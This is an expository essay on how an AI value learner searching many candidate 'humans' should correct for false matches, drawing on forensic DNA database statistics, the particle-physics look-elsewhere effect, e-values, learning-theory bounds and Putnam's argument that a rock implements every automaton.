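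This calculation needs no separate correction for the search, because the prior already includes one. If a billion candidates share the prior equally, each starts with about a billionth. A learner that also divided its likelihood ratio by a billion would correct for the search twice, and its odds on a randomly tested candidate that matched would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a trillion. The opposite mistake is to give the matching candidate a prior of 50%, as if someone had pointed it out in advance, which repeats the prosecutor's fallacy.

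Some candidates can have higher priors than others. In their 2017 paper, Slooten and Meester describe a crime in a population with one group of 10 million people and another of 100,000. Before any testing, the culprit is equally likely to come from either group. The same DNA evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 180 million, gives odds of guilt of 9 to 1 for a member of the larger group and 910 to 1 for a member of the smaller one. A value learner could give half of its prior to a million candidates that resemble living things, and spread the other half over a billion odd decoding rules applied to things like dust grains. If p is 10^-6, a match in the first group, considered on its own, has a one in three chance of being the right one, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for a match in the second. Unequal priors help only if the humans are more likely to be in the smaller group, and the match itself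 cannot establish that.

Widening the search can make a lone match less reliable. In the DNA example with 100,000 profiles, the odds that a lone match was right were 25 to 1. Slooten and Meester then enlarge the database to 2 million people, which raises the chance that it contains the source from 20% to 50%. A search produces exactly one match 49% of the time, up from 21%, but the odds that this match is right fall to 5 to 1. Most of the new people were unlikely to be the source, but any of them could match by coincidence. A learner that adds millions of far-fetched decoding rules to its list runs the same risk. This is consistent with Balding and Donnelly's argument that, once a particular person has matched, checking more people and ruling them out can only raise the probability that this person is the source.

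If the search covers every possible candidate, the humans are certainly among them, and only one candidate matches, then that candidate must be the humans. Balding and Donnelly's example of this is a database of everyone on earth. But a learner in the running example should be very suspicious of a lone match, because it expects a thousand false matches and the probability of getting none is practically zero. A lone match would more likely mean that its estimate of p was far too high, that the candidates were not independent, or that the search had skipped most of the list.

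### When the humans are not on the list

The list of candidates might not include the humans. The learner's world model may have no single variable for them, as when Soares's diamond machine could not find carbon after its model of physics changed. Or the humans may be in the model, but identifying them would require a longer decoding rule than any the learner tries.

A candidate can match and still be the wrong one. Washington Monthly reports that in 2004, Chicago detectives investigating a string of robberies searched the Illinois offender database for a DNA profile from skin cells left at one of the scenes. The profile matched Diane Myers, but the detectives could rule her out because records showed she had been in jail when the crimes took place. A value learner would need a similar check that didn't depend on the evidence it had used for the search.

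Without one, a lot depends on π_0, the prior probability that the humans are missing. In the running example, the search tells the learner almost nothing about this. If it starts with a 10% probability that they are missing and finds about a thousand matches, it should still put the probability at about 10%. A stricter test is more informative. With a billion wrong candidates, a p of 10^-10 and exactly one match, the results are:

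| Prior probability that the humans are missing | Probability that the lone match is the humans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 9% |

More evidence can compensate for a pessimistic prior. If p were 10^-12, a lone match would have a 91% chance of being right even if the learner had started 99% sure that the humans were missing. If nothing matched, the learner could conclude that the humans were missing, since the running example assumes that the real humans always pass the test.

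A learner that leaves π_0 out of the formula assumes that the humans are on the list, so it will be certain that any lone match is right. If p is 10^-10 and the humans are missing from the list, there is about a 9% chance that exactly one wrong candidate will match, and the learner will then be certain that this candidate is right.

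## How do particle physicists correct for a wide search, and does their method carry over?

Physicists searching for a new particle can't count the possibilities as they could count the profiles in a DNA database, because the particle could have any mass within a continuous range. A value learner has a similar problem if there are no clear boundaries between its candidates, so the physicists' method might suit it better than the one used for DNA databases.

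Most heavy particles decay almost at once, so physicists calculate their masses from the particles they decay into. They plot the masses from many collisions as a histogram. Known processes produce a smooth background, and a new particle would add a bump at its mass. The background also fluctuates by chance, so a bump can appear even where there is no new particle.

The local p-value is the probability that the background alone would produce a bump at least as large as the observed one at the same mass. The global p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the range searched. Someone who searches the whole range and reports the local p-value overstates the evidence, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

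Physicists usually convert p-values into standard deviations, or σ. A 3σ result has a p-value of about 1 in 740, a 4σ result about 1 in 32,000, and a 5σ result about 1 in 3.5 million. A match in the running example has a p-value of one in a million, which is 4.8σ.

### Counting places that overlap

The two formulas used earlier to count false matches are called the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections. The Bonferroni correction is Np, where p is the smallest p-value in a search and N is the number of tests. The Šidák correction, for independent tests, is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

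The Bonferroni correction is usually too strict for a mass range. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, show this with a simulated search for a bump 0.2 units wide in a range of 10 units. They tested 350 evenly spaced masses, so the Bonferroni trial factor is 350. In 300,000 simulated experiments with no particle, the actual trial factor for a 3.2σ bump was about 50. Tests at neighbouring masses use mostly the same data, so one fluctuation raises all of them. Testing ten times as many masses would raise the Bonferroni factor to 3,500 but barely change the actual one.

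### From upcrossings to a trial factor

The statistician Robert Davies developed a better correction in papers from 1977 and 1987. At every mass, physicists can calculate how much better a model with a bump fits the data than a model without one. The usual score, q, is twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting bump at that mass and no bump. Its square root is the local significance, so a 5σ bump has a q of 25.

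Plotted against mass, q is a curve that wanders up and down. If the curve exceeds some level c anywhere, it must either start above c or cross c on the way up. It follows that

global p-value ≤ local p-value + expected number of upcrossings of c

When c is high, upcrossings are so rare that the two sides are almost equal.

The expected number of upcrossings is hard to calculate directly. Simulating it at 5σ would take around 10 million simulated experiments. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a shortcut. They count upcrossings at a low level c₀, where a typical simulation has several, and then use Davies's result for how the number falls as the level rises. If the strength of the signal is the only thing to fit at each mass, the rule is

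upcrossings of c = upcrossings of c₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

In their example, q rose past 0.5 an average of 4.34 times in each of 100 simulated experiments without a particle. Raising the level to 25 divides this average by about 209,000, leaving 0.000021 upcrossings. The probability that q exceeds 25 at one mass chosen in advance is 0.00000057. Adding the two numbers and dividing by the second gives a trial factor of about 37, which reduces a local 5σ to a global 4.25σ. For a 3σ bump the trial factor is 24, so a bump with a local probability of 1 in 740 appears somewhere in about 3% of searches. Gross and Vitells compared their formula with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for large bumps.

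For large bumps the result simplifies to

trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × R × Z

Here Z is the local significance in σ and R is the effective number of independent regions, 5.6 in this example. The trial factor grows with Z because a taller bump pins down the mass more precisely, so the range contains more positions that the data could tell apart. For narrow bumps, Grosso and colleagues put it another way:

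trial factor ≈ 1 + κ × (scan range / bump width)

The multiplier κ is 0.93 at 3σ and 1.5 at 5σ. Physicists often shorten the trial factor to "range over resolution", because the detector's resolution usually determines a bump's width. A search for wider bumps in the same data has a smaller trial factor, since there are fewer distinct places for a wide bump to be.

### The Higgs boson and the 5σ rule

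*Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012) reported the discovery of the Higgs boson with ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The bump at a mass of about 126 GeV had a local p-value of 1.7 × 10^-9, or 5.9σ. Over the full search range of 110 to 600 GeV, the global p-value was 1.7 × 10^-7, or 5.1σ, so the trial factor was about 100. Over 110 to 150 GeV, the global significance was 5.3σ, which implies a trial factor of about 34. The trial factor falls only to a third in a range a twelfth as wide, probably because the detector's resolution is finer at low masses, so more of the independent places where a bump could appear are there.

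ATLAS and CMS, the collider's other general-purpose detector, later recorded an excess near 750 GeV, with local significances of 3.9σ and 3.4σ. According to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), the excess disappeared when more data came in.

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at 5σ. The rule goes back to Rosenfeld's *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?* (1968), which estimated how many chances physicists had to mistake a random fluctuation for a particle. They were calculating about 35 million masses a year and plotting them in some 15,000 histograms. Each histogram offered at least ten opportunities for a deceptive bump, which made 150,000 potential bumps a year. Each had a 1 in 32,000 chance of reaching 4σ at random, so four or five would do so every year. Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". With 100,000 potential bumps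 a year, a false 5σ bump would appear about once every 35 years.

Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch tested physicists' judgement with a program called GAME. When someone brought in a 4σ peak, the program mixed the real histogram with 100 simulated ones that contained no particle signal. Other physicists then picked the most surprising histogram, and often chose a simulated one.

The 5σ rule has other purposes too. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if physicists have underestimated their systematic errors by a factor of two, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and its p-value rises by a factor of 20,000. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) adds that an unlikely phenomenon needs stronger evidence, although most physicists expected the Higgs boson to be found. Lyons suggests varying the threshold with the claim, from 3σ for a process that established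 theory already predicts to more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls the 5σ threshold "crude protection" and notes that many physicists no longer know where it came from.

A value learner should not adopt the physicists' 5σ threshold. Rosenfeld's rule suited a field with about 100,000 potential bumps a year, but a billion wrong candidates would produce about 290 false matches at 5σ. To keep the chance of any false match across a billion independent candidates at the 5σ level, the learner would need a chance-match probability of about 3 × 10^-16 per candidate, which is 8.1σ, or 52 bits of evidence.

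No threshold of this kind measures how well the evidence fits the right answer. In an example from Lyons, the background should produce 1 event, and a new particle would raise the expected number to 10. Physicists observe 10, a 5σ result with a likelihood ratio of more than a million to one in favour of the particle. They then collect ten times as much data, so they should see 10 events without the particle or 100 with it, and they observe 31. This is again about 5σ, but the likelihood ratio favours the background by 120 million to one.

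The same thing can happen to a learner that tolerates errors. Suppose a decoding rule correctly predicts 75 of a person's 100 yes-or-no choices. A coin would do at least that well about once in 3.5 million tries, so the rule beats chance at 5σ. But if the correct rule would get each choice right 95% of the time, a score of 75 is about 12,000 times more probable for a coin than for the correct rule. The learner should reject both explanations, that the rule is correct and that it matched by chance, and look for a third.

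### Paying for the search in advance

A Bayesian can correct for the search without simulations. To compare "there is a particle somewhere in this range" with "there is no particle", they average the likelihood over every possible mass. Only masses near the peak contribute much, so the evidence for a particle is roughly the likelihood ratio at the peak multiplied by the fraction of the range that the data still allow. The inverse of that fraction is the Occam factor, which penalizes hypotheses that could have fitted many different results.

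Bayer and Seljak (*The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, 2020) showed that the Occam factor for the unknown mass can serve as the trial factor. In the simulated search with 350 masses, their method gives an average trial factor of 52 for a 3.2σ bump, compared with 50 from brute-force simulation. The likelihood ratio at the peak of such a bump is about 148. If the signal's strength is known, dividing this ratio by the trial factor leaves evidence of only about 3 to 1 for a particle somewhere in the range.

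The physicists' correction is linked to the forensic one because the prior is divided among a particle's possible masses, just as it is among the suspects on the island. A learner that has already divided its prior among its candidates should therefore not apply a trial factor as well.

Bayer and Seljak's method needs a prior on the signal's strength, which is also unknown. A broad prior would add a second penalty unrelated to where physicists looked, so they set the prior's width from the observed strength. They acknowledge that a pure Bayesian might object to this unusual choice, because a prior is not supposed to depend on the data.

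E-values offer another way to correct for a wide search in advance. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most one if the null hypothesis (the claim that nothing unusual is going on) is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes an e-value as the payoff from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of turning $1 into $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Likelihood ratios are the basic example, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes e-values as generalising them to null hypotheses that allow more than one distribution of the data.

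In the running example, a fair $1 bet on one wrong candidate pays $1 million if the candidate matches and nothing otherwise. After a search of a billion candidates, there is always a winning bet to point to, so the largest payoff means little. The valid procedure spreads the dollar evenly over the candidates before the search. With a billionth of a dollar on each, every match pays a tenth of a cent. A thousand false matches return the original dollar, and 1,001 matches return $1.001. This agrees with Slooten and Meester's rule for whether the right person is on a list, because both use the average likelihood ratio.

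The learner can also bet more on some candidates than on others, just as it can give some candidates higher priors. The bet stays fair even if the candidates' matches are correlated, as long as the learner decides how much to bet on each candidate before it sees the evidence.

### Looking again and again

E-values also deal with repeated looks. Physicists who check their data every month have more chances to see a temporary fluctuation than those who check once. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect. They consider it modest at 5σ, partly because physicists usually analyse their data in a few large batches. A learner that updates with every new observation would look far more often.

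If a gambler keeps reinvesting the winnings from fair bets, the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. Suppose a learner picks one dust grain, one decoding rule and one starting moment, and bets that the grain's drifts will match a person's choices. Each match doubles its money, and the first mismatch loses everything. The chance of 20 matches in a row is about one in a million, and checking after each choice doesn't change that.

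A grain with a million possible starting moments can have a 61% chance of matching twenty choices from at least one of them. A learner that chooses the starting moment after seeing the matches is picking the best of a million bets. It can let a single bet run as long as it likes, but to consider other starting moments, it must split the original dollar among them all.

The odds also have to be fair for every kind of wrong candidate. If the person answered yes twenty times and a grain has a 60% chance of drifting in the direction that means "yes", the bet that was fair for an unbiased grain returns an average of $38. Chugg and colleagues explain that a valid e-value must use the lowest payoff among fair bets against each possibility the null hypothesis allows. This is safe, but evidence accumulates more slowly, and the designers have to know what the possibilities are.

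### What counts as elsewhere

A trial factor depends on which searches it covers. In an example from Grosso and colleagues, a graduate student counts the masses in one analysis, the leader of a research programme counts every analysis in it, and a laboratory director could count every experiment on the site. A 3σ bump that interests the student may therefore be unremarkable to the director. Physicists usually correct for the single analysis and rely on the 5σ threshold to account for the other searches. Grosso and colleagues recommend that physicists state what they counted and require 5σ after the correction instead of before it.

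Physicists can correct for a larger search if they can simulate all of it. One search at the Tevatron, an American collider, covered 5,036 mass distributions from 399 combinations of particles. The physicists repeated the whole search on simulated background data and recorded the most significant bump each time, which gave them the global p-value directly.

For a value learner, the "elsewhere" in the look-elsewhere effect includes more than the candidates in one run. If engineers train a hundred learners and keep the one whose answer looks most sensible, they have added a second search. Treating the runs as independent and applying a Bonferroni correction would require about seven more bits of evidence. Engineers who adjust a single learner until its answer looks right are also searching, but nobody has a list of the alternatives they would have accepted.

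### The search inside a trained model

Some newer physics searches have the same problem. Physicists train a flexible model to find any difference between their data and the expected background, instead of sliding a bump of fixed shape along a range. In one round of training, the model can adapt to a fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data. Physicists have no list of places to count, and they can't easily measure how the model's effective resolution depends on its design and training. The same is true for a learner that adjusts its decoding rule gradually.

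The most direct remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, including the training, on many datasets that contain no signal, which shows how good a fit the training can find by chance. This works for any model, but calibrating a 5σ result takes about 10 million rounds of training. The upcrossing shortcut doesn't help, because it requires the scores to have a mathematical form that flexible models' scores generally lack.

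Physicists can also restrict the model. Grosso and colleagues describe one built from a few localised functions, which cannot pick out more separate regions than it has functions. A more restricted model fits fewer accidental patterns, but it may miss a real signal with fine detail. A decoding rule for "the humans" may need a lot of detail, so a similar restriction could exclude the correct rule.

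The oldest solution is to search with one part of the data and test with another. Suppose a learner starts with a billion candidates and a record of forty yes-or-no choices. It searches using the first twenty choices, which leaves the real humans and about 1,000 wrong candidates. It then tests these on the other twenty choices, where each wrong candidate has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The expected number of false matches is about 0.001, and the learner can calculate this from the number of candidates it tested, without knowing how many it started with.

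The learner has to keep all the finalists, though, because any one of them is almost certainly wrong. The two sets of choices must also be independent, so a decoding rule trained on all forty choices cannot be fairly tested on any of them.

### Overlapping candidates

A learner may know only the raw count of its candidates, including near-copies. If each of a billion distinct candidates came with a thousand near-copies, the raw count would be a trillion. A Bonferroni correction based on the raw count would still be valid, but it would require ten more bits of evidence than necessary.

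The upcrossing method could save those ten bits only if the score changed smoothly from one candidate to the next. It might change smoothly enough across a family of near-copies, such as versions of humanity with slightly different boundaries. The candidates need not lie along a single line, because Vitells and Gross later extended the method to two or more dimensions and tested it on a search for neutrino sources across the sky.

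Changing one symbol in a computer program can change its whole output, so decoding rules that look almost identical can have very different scores. Grosso and colleagues produced similar jumps in the score by spacing the tested masses more widely than the bump. The tests became nearly independent and the Bonferroni correction was accurate, but the upcrossing estimate was about twice as high as it should have been. A learner with a mixed collection of candidates is probably better off with Bonferroni, even if the correction wastes some evidence on near-copies.

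### A world without the humans

Physicists can simulate collisions that produce no new particle because they can predict what known processes will do. It is much less clear how a value learner's designers could simulate its evidence in a world without humans. Removing the people from the simulation should also remove the commands, the labels and the AI itself, because people made them. If the designers keep that evidence, they must decide what else produced it, and each answer gives a different rate of false matches.

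The designers could instead leave the world model unchanged, generate a record of twenty choices by tossing a coin, and have the learner search for the person who made them. No such person exists, so every match is false. The running example would produce about 1,000 false matches, which the designers could count without estimating p or working out how much the candidates overlap. This resembles the permutation tests that Grosso and colleagues describe, in which statisticians shuffle the labels on real data. Nobody appears to have tried it on a value learner.

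A record generated by coin tosses would probably give too low a count of chance matches. Real choices have patterns, such as daily routines, and many other things in the world also follow a daily cycle, so they would match a real record more often than a random one. The test would also miss companies, recordings and simulated people, because their matches are not due to chance.

Gross and Vitells's idea of counting at a low level could still be useful. About 977,000 of the billion wrong candidates should match the first ten choices. If each further choice removes half of those that remain, about 950 will be left after twenty choices and 0.0009 after forty. The learner could count the early matches and extrapolate to a number of choices at which false matches are too rare to count. Davies's mathematics justifies the extrapolation in physics, but for a learner the halving is only an assumption,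 and it fails for any candidate that predicts people better than chance.

### No natural range or resolution

The physicists' formula depends on the ratio of range to resolution, and a space of concepts has no obvious range or resolution. The evidence does provide a kind of resolution, because twenty yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2^20 (about a million) patterns of behaviour. A billion candidates must therefore include many that the evidence cannot separate.

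In physics, confusing two candidates that fit the data equally well is usually harmless. If two masses are closer together than the detector's resolution, they describe almost the same particle, and a physicist who picks the wrong one is off by a fraction of a GeV. But a dust grain and a person can match on the same twenty answers and have little else in common, so a value learner that picks the wrong one may be completely wrong about what to do next.

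The search range is a bigger problem. Physicists can stop a search at the mass where their experiment would no longer detect the particle, but decoding rules have no maximum length. Each additional binary digit doubles the number of possible rules, so the longest rules make up most of any count. Similarly, when physicists search for bumps of unknown width, the narrowest bumps account for most of the trial factor. Grosso and colleagues advise them to choose the minimum width on physical grounds, such as the detector's resolution, but a learner has no detector to limit the length of its rules.

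Splitting a dollar equally over an endless list of rules would put nothing on each one. The learner can still bet on every rule if the bets shrink quickly enough to add up to a dollar, for instance if it bets less on rules that take longer to describe.

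## How much evidence is enough when the hypotheses are programs?

A larger search needs more evidence, but the amount grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. The island formula puts the odds that a randomly tested match is right at 1/(Np). Taking base-2 logarithms turns this into a sum:

bits of evidence needed = log₂ N + log₂ (target odds)

In the running example, log₂ N is 29.9. To be 99% sure, the learner needs odds of 99 to 1, which adds 6.6 bits. The total is 36.5 bits, which corresponds to a chance-match probability of about 10^-11. A one-in-a-million match supplies only 20 bits.

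Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, does the same calculation for a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets. A black box always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each independent box supplies two bits of evidence. Ten boxes supply 20 bits, and about 125 losing tickets will still pass all ten. With 14 boxes, the odds are 2 to 1 that a ticket that passes them all is the winner. A gambler who wants less than a 1% chance of being wrong needs 17 boxes, or 34 bits.

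A reader's comment on the essay points out that a gambler who tests every ticket does a little better than this. With 14 boxes, picking at random among the tickets that pass wins 79% of the time instead of 67%, because often no losing ticket passes. A value learner that tests all billion candidates can likewise reach 99% with about one bit less evidence.

A single choice usually provides little evidence. Suppose a wrong candidate agrees with each of a person's choices 93.3% of the time, perhaps because most choices are easy to predict. Each independent choice provides 0.1 bits, so the learner needs about 365 of them. If it also tries 2^20 decoding rules on each entity, the number of candidates grows about a million times, but the learner needs only 20 more bits, or 200 more choices.

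| Wrong candidates | Bits for 99% confidence | Choices at 0.1 bits each | Local significance for a global 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 66 | 5σ |
| 10^6 | 26.6 | 266 | 7.2σ |
| 10^9 | 36.5 | 365 | 8.1σ |
| 10^9 × 2^20 | 56.5 | 565 | 9.6σ |
| 10^100 | 338.8 | 3,388 | 22σ |

The last column applies the physicists' stricter 5σ standard to the whole search. The number of standard deviations required grows roughly as the square root of the number of bits. A learner that gradually adjusts a decoding rule of 333 binary digits is selecting from about 10^100 candidates, though no learner could test that many one at a time, since the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

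The number of choices needed is less predictable if even the correct rule makes mistakes. A rule that predicts 68% of a person's yes-or-no choices also supplies an average of 0.1 bits of evidence per choice when compared with a coin flip, but after 365 choices the total could easily be ten bits above or below 36.5. The choices also have to be independent. A year of records showing that someone drinks coffee every morning contains 365 choices, but little more information than a month of those records.

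Learning theorists have a version of the same rule. Leslie Valiant published it in 1984, and Scott Aaronson explains it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If a learner picks any of N hypotheses that fits all its examples, it needs

number of examples = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

where ε is the error rate it will tolerate and δ is the chance it will accept of exceeding that rate. The proof is short. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε agrees with m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying by N gives an upper limit on the chance that any such hypothesis survives, which is the Np formula again. With a billion hypotheses, an ε of 6.7% and a δ of 1%, the learner needs 378 examples, close to the 365 above.

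Valiant's theorem guarantees accurate predictions about further choices of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the person who makes them. It also doesn't give a method for finding a hypothesis that fits the data. Aaronson notes that for some natural learning problems, any fast method would also break widely used encryption.

### An endless list of programs

A learner can search an infinite list of decoding rules if it gives less weight to longer ones. A simplicity prior does this by treating each rule as a program and assigning a program of L bits a weight of about 2^-L.

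If every string of bits were a program, these weights would add up to infinity, because the 2^L strings of each length L would add one to the total. The usual remedy is a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total to one or less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) describes how to convert any ordinary code into one of this kind by adding 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, or about 14 bits for a 100-bit program.

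In statistics, the same procedure is a Bonferroni correction that divides the acceptable chance of a false match, α, unequally among the tests. *Frasian Inference* (2012) explains that the guarantee still holds as long as no share is negative and the shares add up to one. If a program's share of α is 2^-L, it passes only if

bits of evidence ≥ L + log₂ (1/α)

The expected number of false matches on the whole infinite list is then at most α. The running example is the special case where every candidate has the same weight, because it takes 30 bits to number a billion candidates.

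Unequal weights help if the humans have a short description, but nobody knows how long the description is. With an α of 1%, a 20-bit description would need 26.6 bits of evidence, ten fewer than in the running example. A 1,000-bit description would need 1,006.6 bits, or about 10,000 choices at 0.1 bits each.

The matching result in learning theory is the Occam's razor bound, which Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves by giving each hypothesis its own share of δ. For a program of L bits that makes no mistakes on m examples, the bound is

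future error rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

and with probability at least 1 − δ it holds for every program at once. A 100-bit rule that fits 1,000 choices perfectly will therefore be wrong about at most 7.4% of future choices, with 99% confidence. The prior doesn't have to reflect anyone's real beliefs, but the learner must fix it before seeing the examples.

Langford also gives an example of a predictor that makes mistakes, a weather forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If nobody used those days to choose the forecaster, the true error rate is probably between 30% and 47%. If somebody used them to choose from a list on which this forecaster had a weight of 0.1, the range widens to 26% to 51%.

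Langford proves that nobody can improve the bound much without extra information about the problem, but such information can make a large difference. For example, if all the hypotheses turn out to be copies of one another, the learner needs no correction. *Occam's hammer* makes the connection with statistics explicit by deriving both learning bounds and a known multiple-testing procedure from one result.

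Researchers now apply such bounds to large neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that a model with billions of parameters can still have a useful bound if it fits the data and compresses to a small size. The shortest program cannot be computed in general, but any valid compression gives an upper limit on its length.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) counts only the compressed size of an adaptor, a small set of adjustments to a language model. The language model adds nothing to L because the researchers froze it beforehand. A value learner could similarly start from a trained world model and count only the decoding rule. The bound would fail if the same evidence had already influenced the choice of world model.

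### Which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Aaronson's version means green before 2030 and blue afterwards. "Bleen" means the reverse. In a language that has these words but lacks "green" and "blue", the hypothesis that all emeralds are green becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", which is longer than "all emeralds are grue".

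The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states the standard result, the invariance theorem, that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the complexity by no more than a constant that is the same for every object. Aaronson describes the constant as the number of bits needed to write an interpreter for one language in the other. He concludes that an awkward vocabulary matters less as learning problems get larger.

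This helps little when the learner has only 365 choices to learn from. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, changing the language could divide the humans' weight by 2^1,000, and the learner would need another 10,000 choices, at 0.1 bits of evidence each, to offset that.

The learner also has to choose its language before it sees the evidence. Otherwise it could pick one that gives the matching dust grain a one-letter name. A language with a short word for "the humans" would make the search easy, but the designers would have to solve the pointers problem before they could define that word.

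### Finding the humans in a large universe

A description of the humans also has to include where they are. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) argues that a theory of the universe is useless for prediction until someone adds an observer localisation program, which locates an observer and extracts what the observer sees. Among theories that fit the observations, he recommends the one with the shortest total length, counting both the theory and its localisation program.

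Hutter gives an extreme example of why the length of a program and the length of the instructions for finding something in its output both matter. Writing the binary numbers one after another produces a string, 11011100101 and so on, that eventually contains every finite pattern, including a complete recording of our universe. A tiny program can generate this string, but specifying where our universe appears in it takes as many bits as the recording.

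Locating one person takes far fewer bits in an ordinary universe. Hutter estimates that numbering the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed in the visible universe takes 75 bits, picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits is negligible next to everything a person observes in a lifetime. But it is three times what the learner needs in the running example, and if each choice provides 0.1 bits, the learner would need 1,110 choices to get it.

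The learner can avoid most of the bits needed to specify a location by describing locations relative to itself. Hutter remarks that a young child who believes it is the centre of the world is always at coordinates (0,0,0). Similarly, the description "whoever types these commands" contains no star number. The learner still has to find itself in its world model, but it can use all its sensor data to do so, not just the record of choices. But the shortest descriptions would then favour whatever is closest to the learner, which might be the keyboard rather than the human.

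### When the rule grows with the data

The scaling rule fails if decoding rules can grow longer as evidence arrives. Suppose a rule is a table that gives each movement of a dust grain its own meaning, so that a leftward drift might mean "yes" for the first choice and "no" for the second. After n choices there are 2^n possible tables, and for any grain exactly one of them fits the whole record.

A particular table fits by chance with probability 2^-n, so the expected number of false matches is always one per grain. A billion grains therefore produce an expected billion false matches, whether after twenty choices or a million.

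In learning theory, how many examples are enough depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a set of hypotheses can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules that answer "yes" between two thresholds and "no" everywhere else have a VC dimension of only two, although there are infinitely many of them, because no such rule can answer yes, no, yes to three points in a row. Aaronson explains that a finite VC dimension allows learning from a finite number of examples, even with infinitely many hypotheses. Tables that can be any length have an infinite VC dimension, so no fixed number of examples is enough in general.

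A simplicity prior handles the tables better than equal weights do. Each new entry adds one bit of evidence by fitting a choice, but it also makes the table one bit longer, so a table never passes the weighted test. A correct rule for the humans stays the same length, so it gains on the tables with each choice. A 1,000-bit rule that predicts every choice overtakes them after roughly 1,000 choices. If it predicts only 68% of choices, it gains a tenth of a bit each time and needs about 10,000.

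### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers of mind have long argued about an extreme case of such a table. In 1988 Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules). He wanted to show that running the right program isn't enough to have a mind, since otherwise rocks would have minds.

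Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Between 12:00 and 12:07, outside influences keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can make it run a program that alternates between A and B by calling its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the others B. John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running WordStar, an early word processor.

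The rock's table has seven entries and takes seven bits to specify, one for each step the rock gets right. Aaronson discusses a version with a waterfall. Suppose 1,000 possible starting states of the waterfall lead to 1,000 different final states. With suitable labels, someone could read the waterfall as carrying out any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, including one that encodes good chess moves. If the labels were fixed in advance, a match to a particular rearrangement would provide about 8,530 bits of evidence. But choosing the labels to produce that match takes the same number of bits, so the match then provides no evidence.

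Chalmers replies that to run a program, a system must pass through the right states and also be disposed to do the right thing in states and with inputs that never came up. Putnam's table covers only a single run. Chalmers compares this to a videotape of his own life, which could go through the same sequence of states but couldn't do anything else. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a similar reply.

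A value learner could apply this test inside its world model. If someone asks "Do you want to stay?" instead of "Do you want to leave?", a person's answer will usually change, but a dust grain's motion won't.

Chalmers shows that simple systems can still pass. A clock and a dial are enough to run every automaton without inputs. If an automaton does have inputs, any system with the right outward behaviour can run it if given a dial and a record of past inputs. He therefore requires the program's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to interact as the program specifies.

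A false match would then need every part to store the whole previous state. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such systems are still logically possible, and that requiring separate regions may exclude some real computers because they move data around in memory. A value learner would also need to know which parts of a person to look for.

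The dispute continues, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses Putnam's argument against computational theories of mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period, every open physical system reproduces the trace of a program's run. This claim is enough to create a problem for a value learner, because a record of someone's choices is also a finite trace.

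Aaronson's reply concerns how much of the computation happens in the interpretation. To get chess moves from a waterfall, someone would have to encode each chess position as a state of the water and decode the result as a move. He conjectures that any program that uses a waterfall this way could play equally well without it, in similar time and memory. Two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if the translation between them is too weak to do the computation by itself.

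This reply also covers a false match that Chalmers's test would miss. Suppose a rule for decoding a dust grain contains a simulation of the person and doesn't use the grain's state. The rule answers new questions correctly and doesn't get longer as evidence arrives. The learner can detect the false match by removing the grain and checking whether the rule still works.

Designers could also prevent such matches by limiting the rules' computing power, but reading a real person's wishes from the physical state of their brain may take a lot of computation too. And as Aaronson notes, a less expressive language can make some descriptions exponentially longer.

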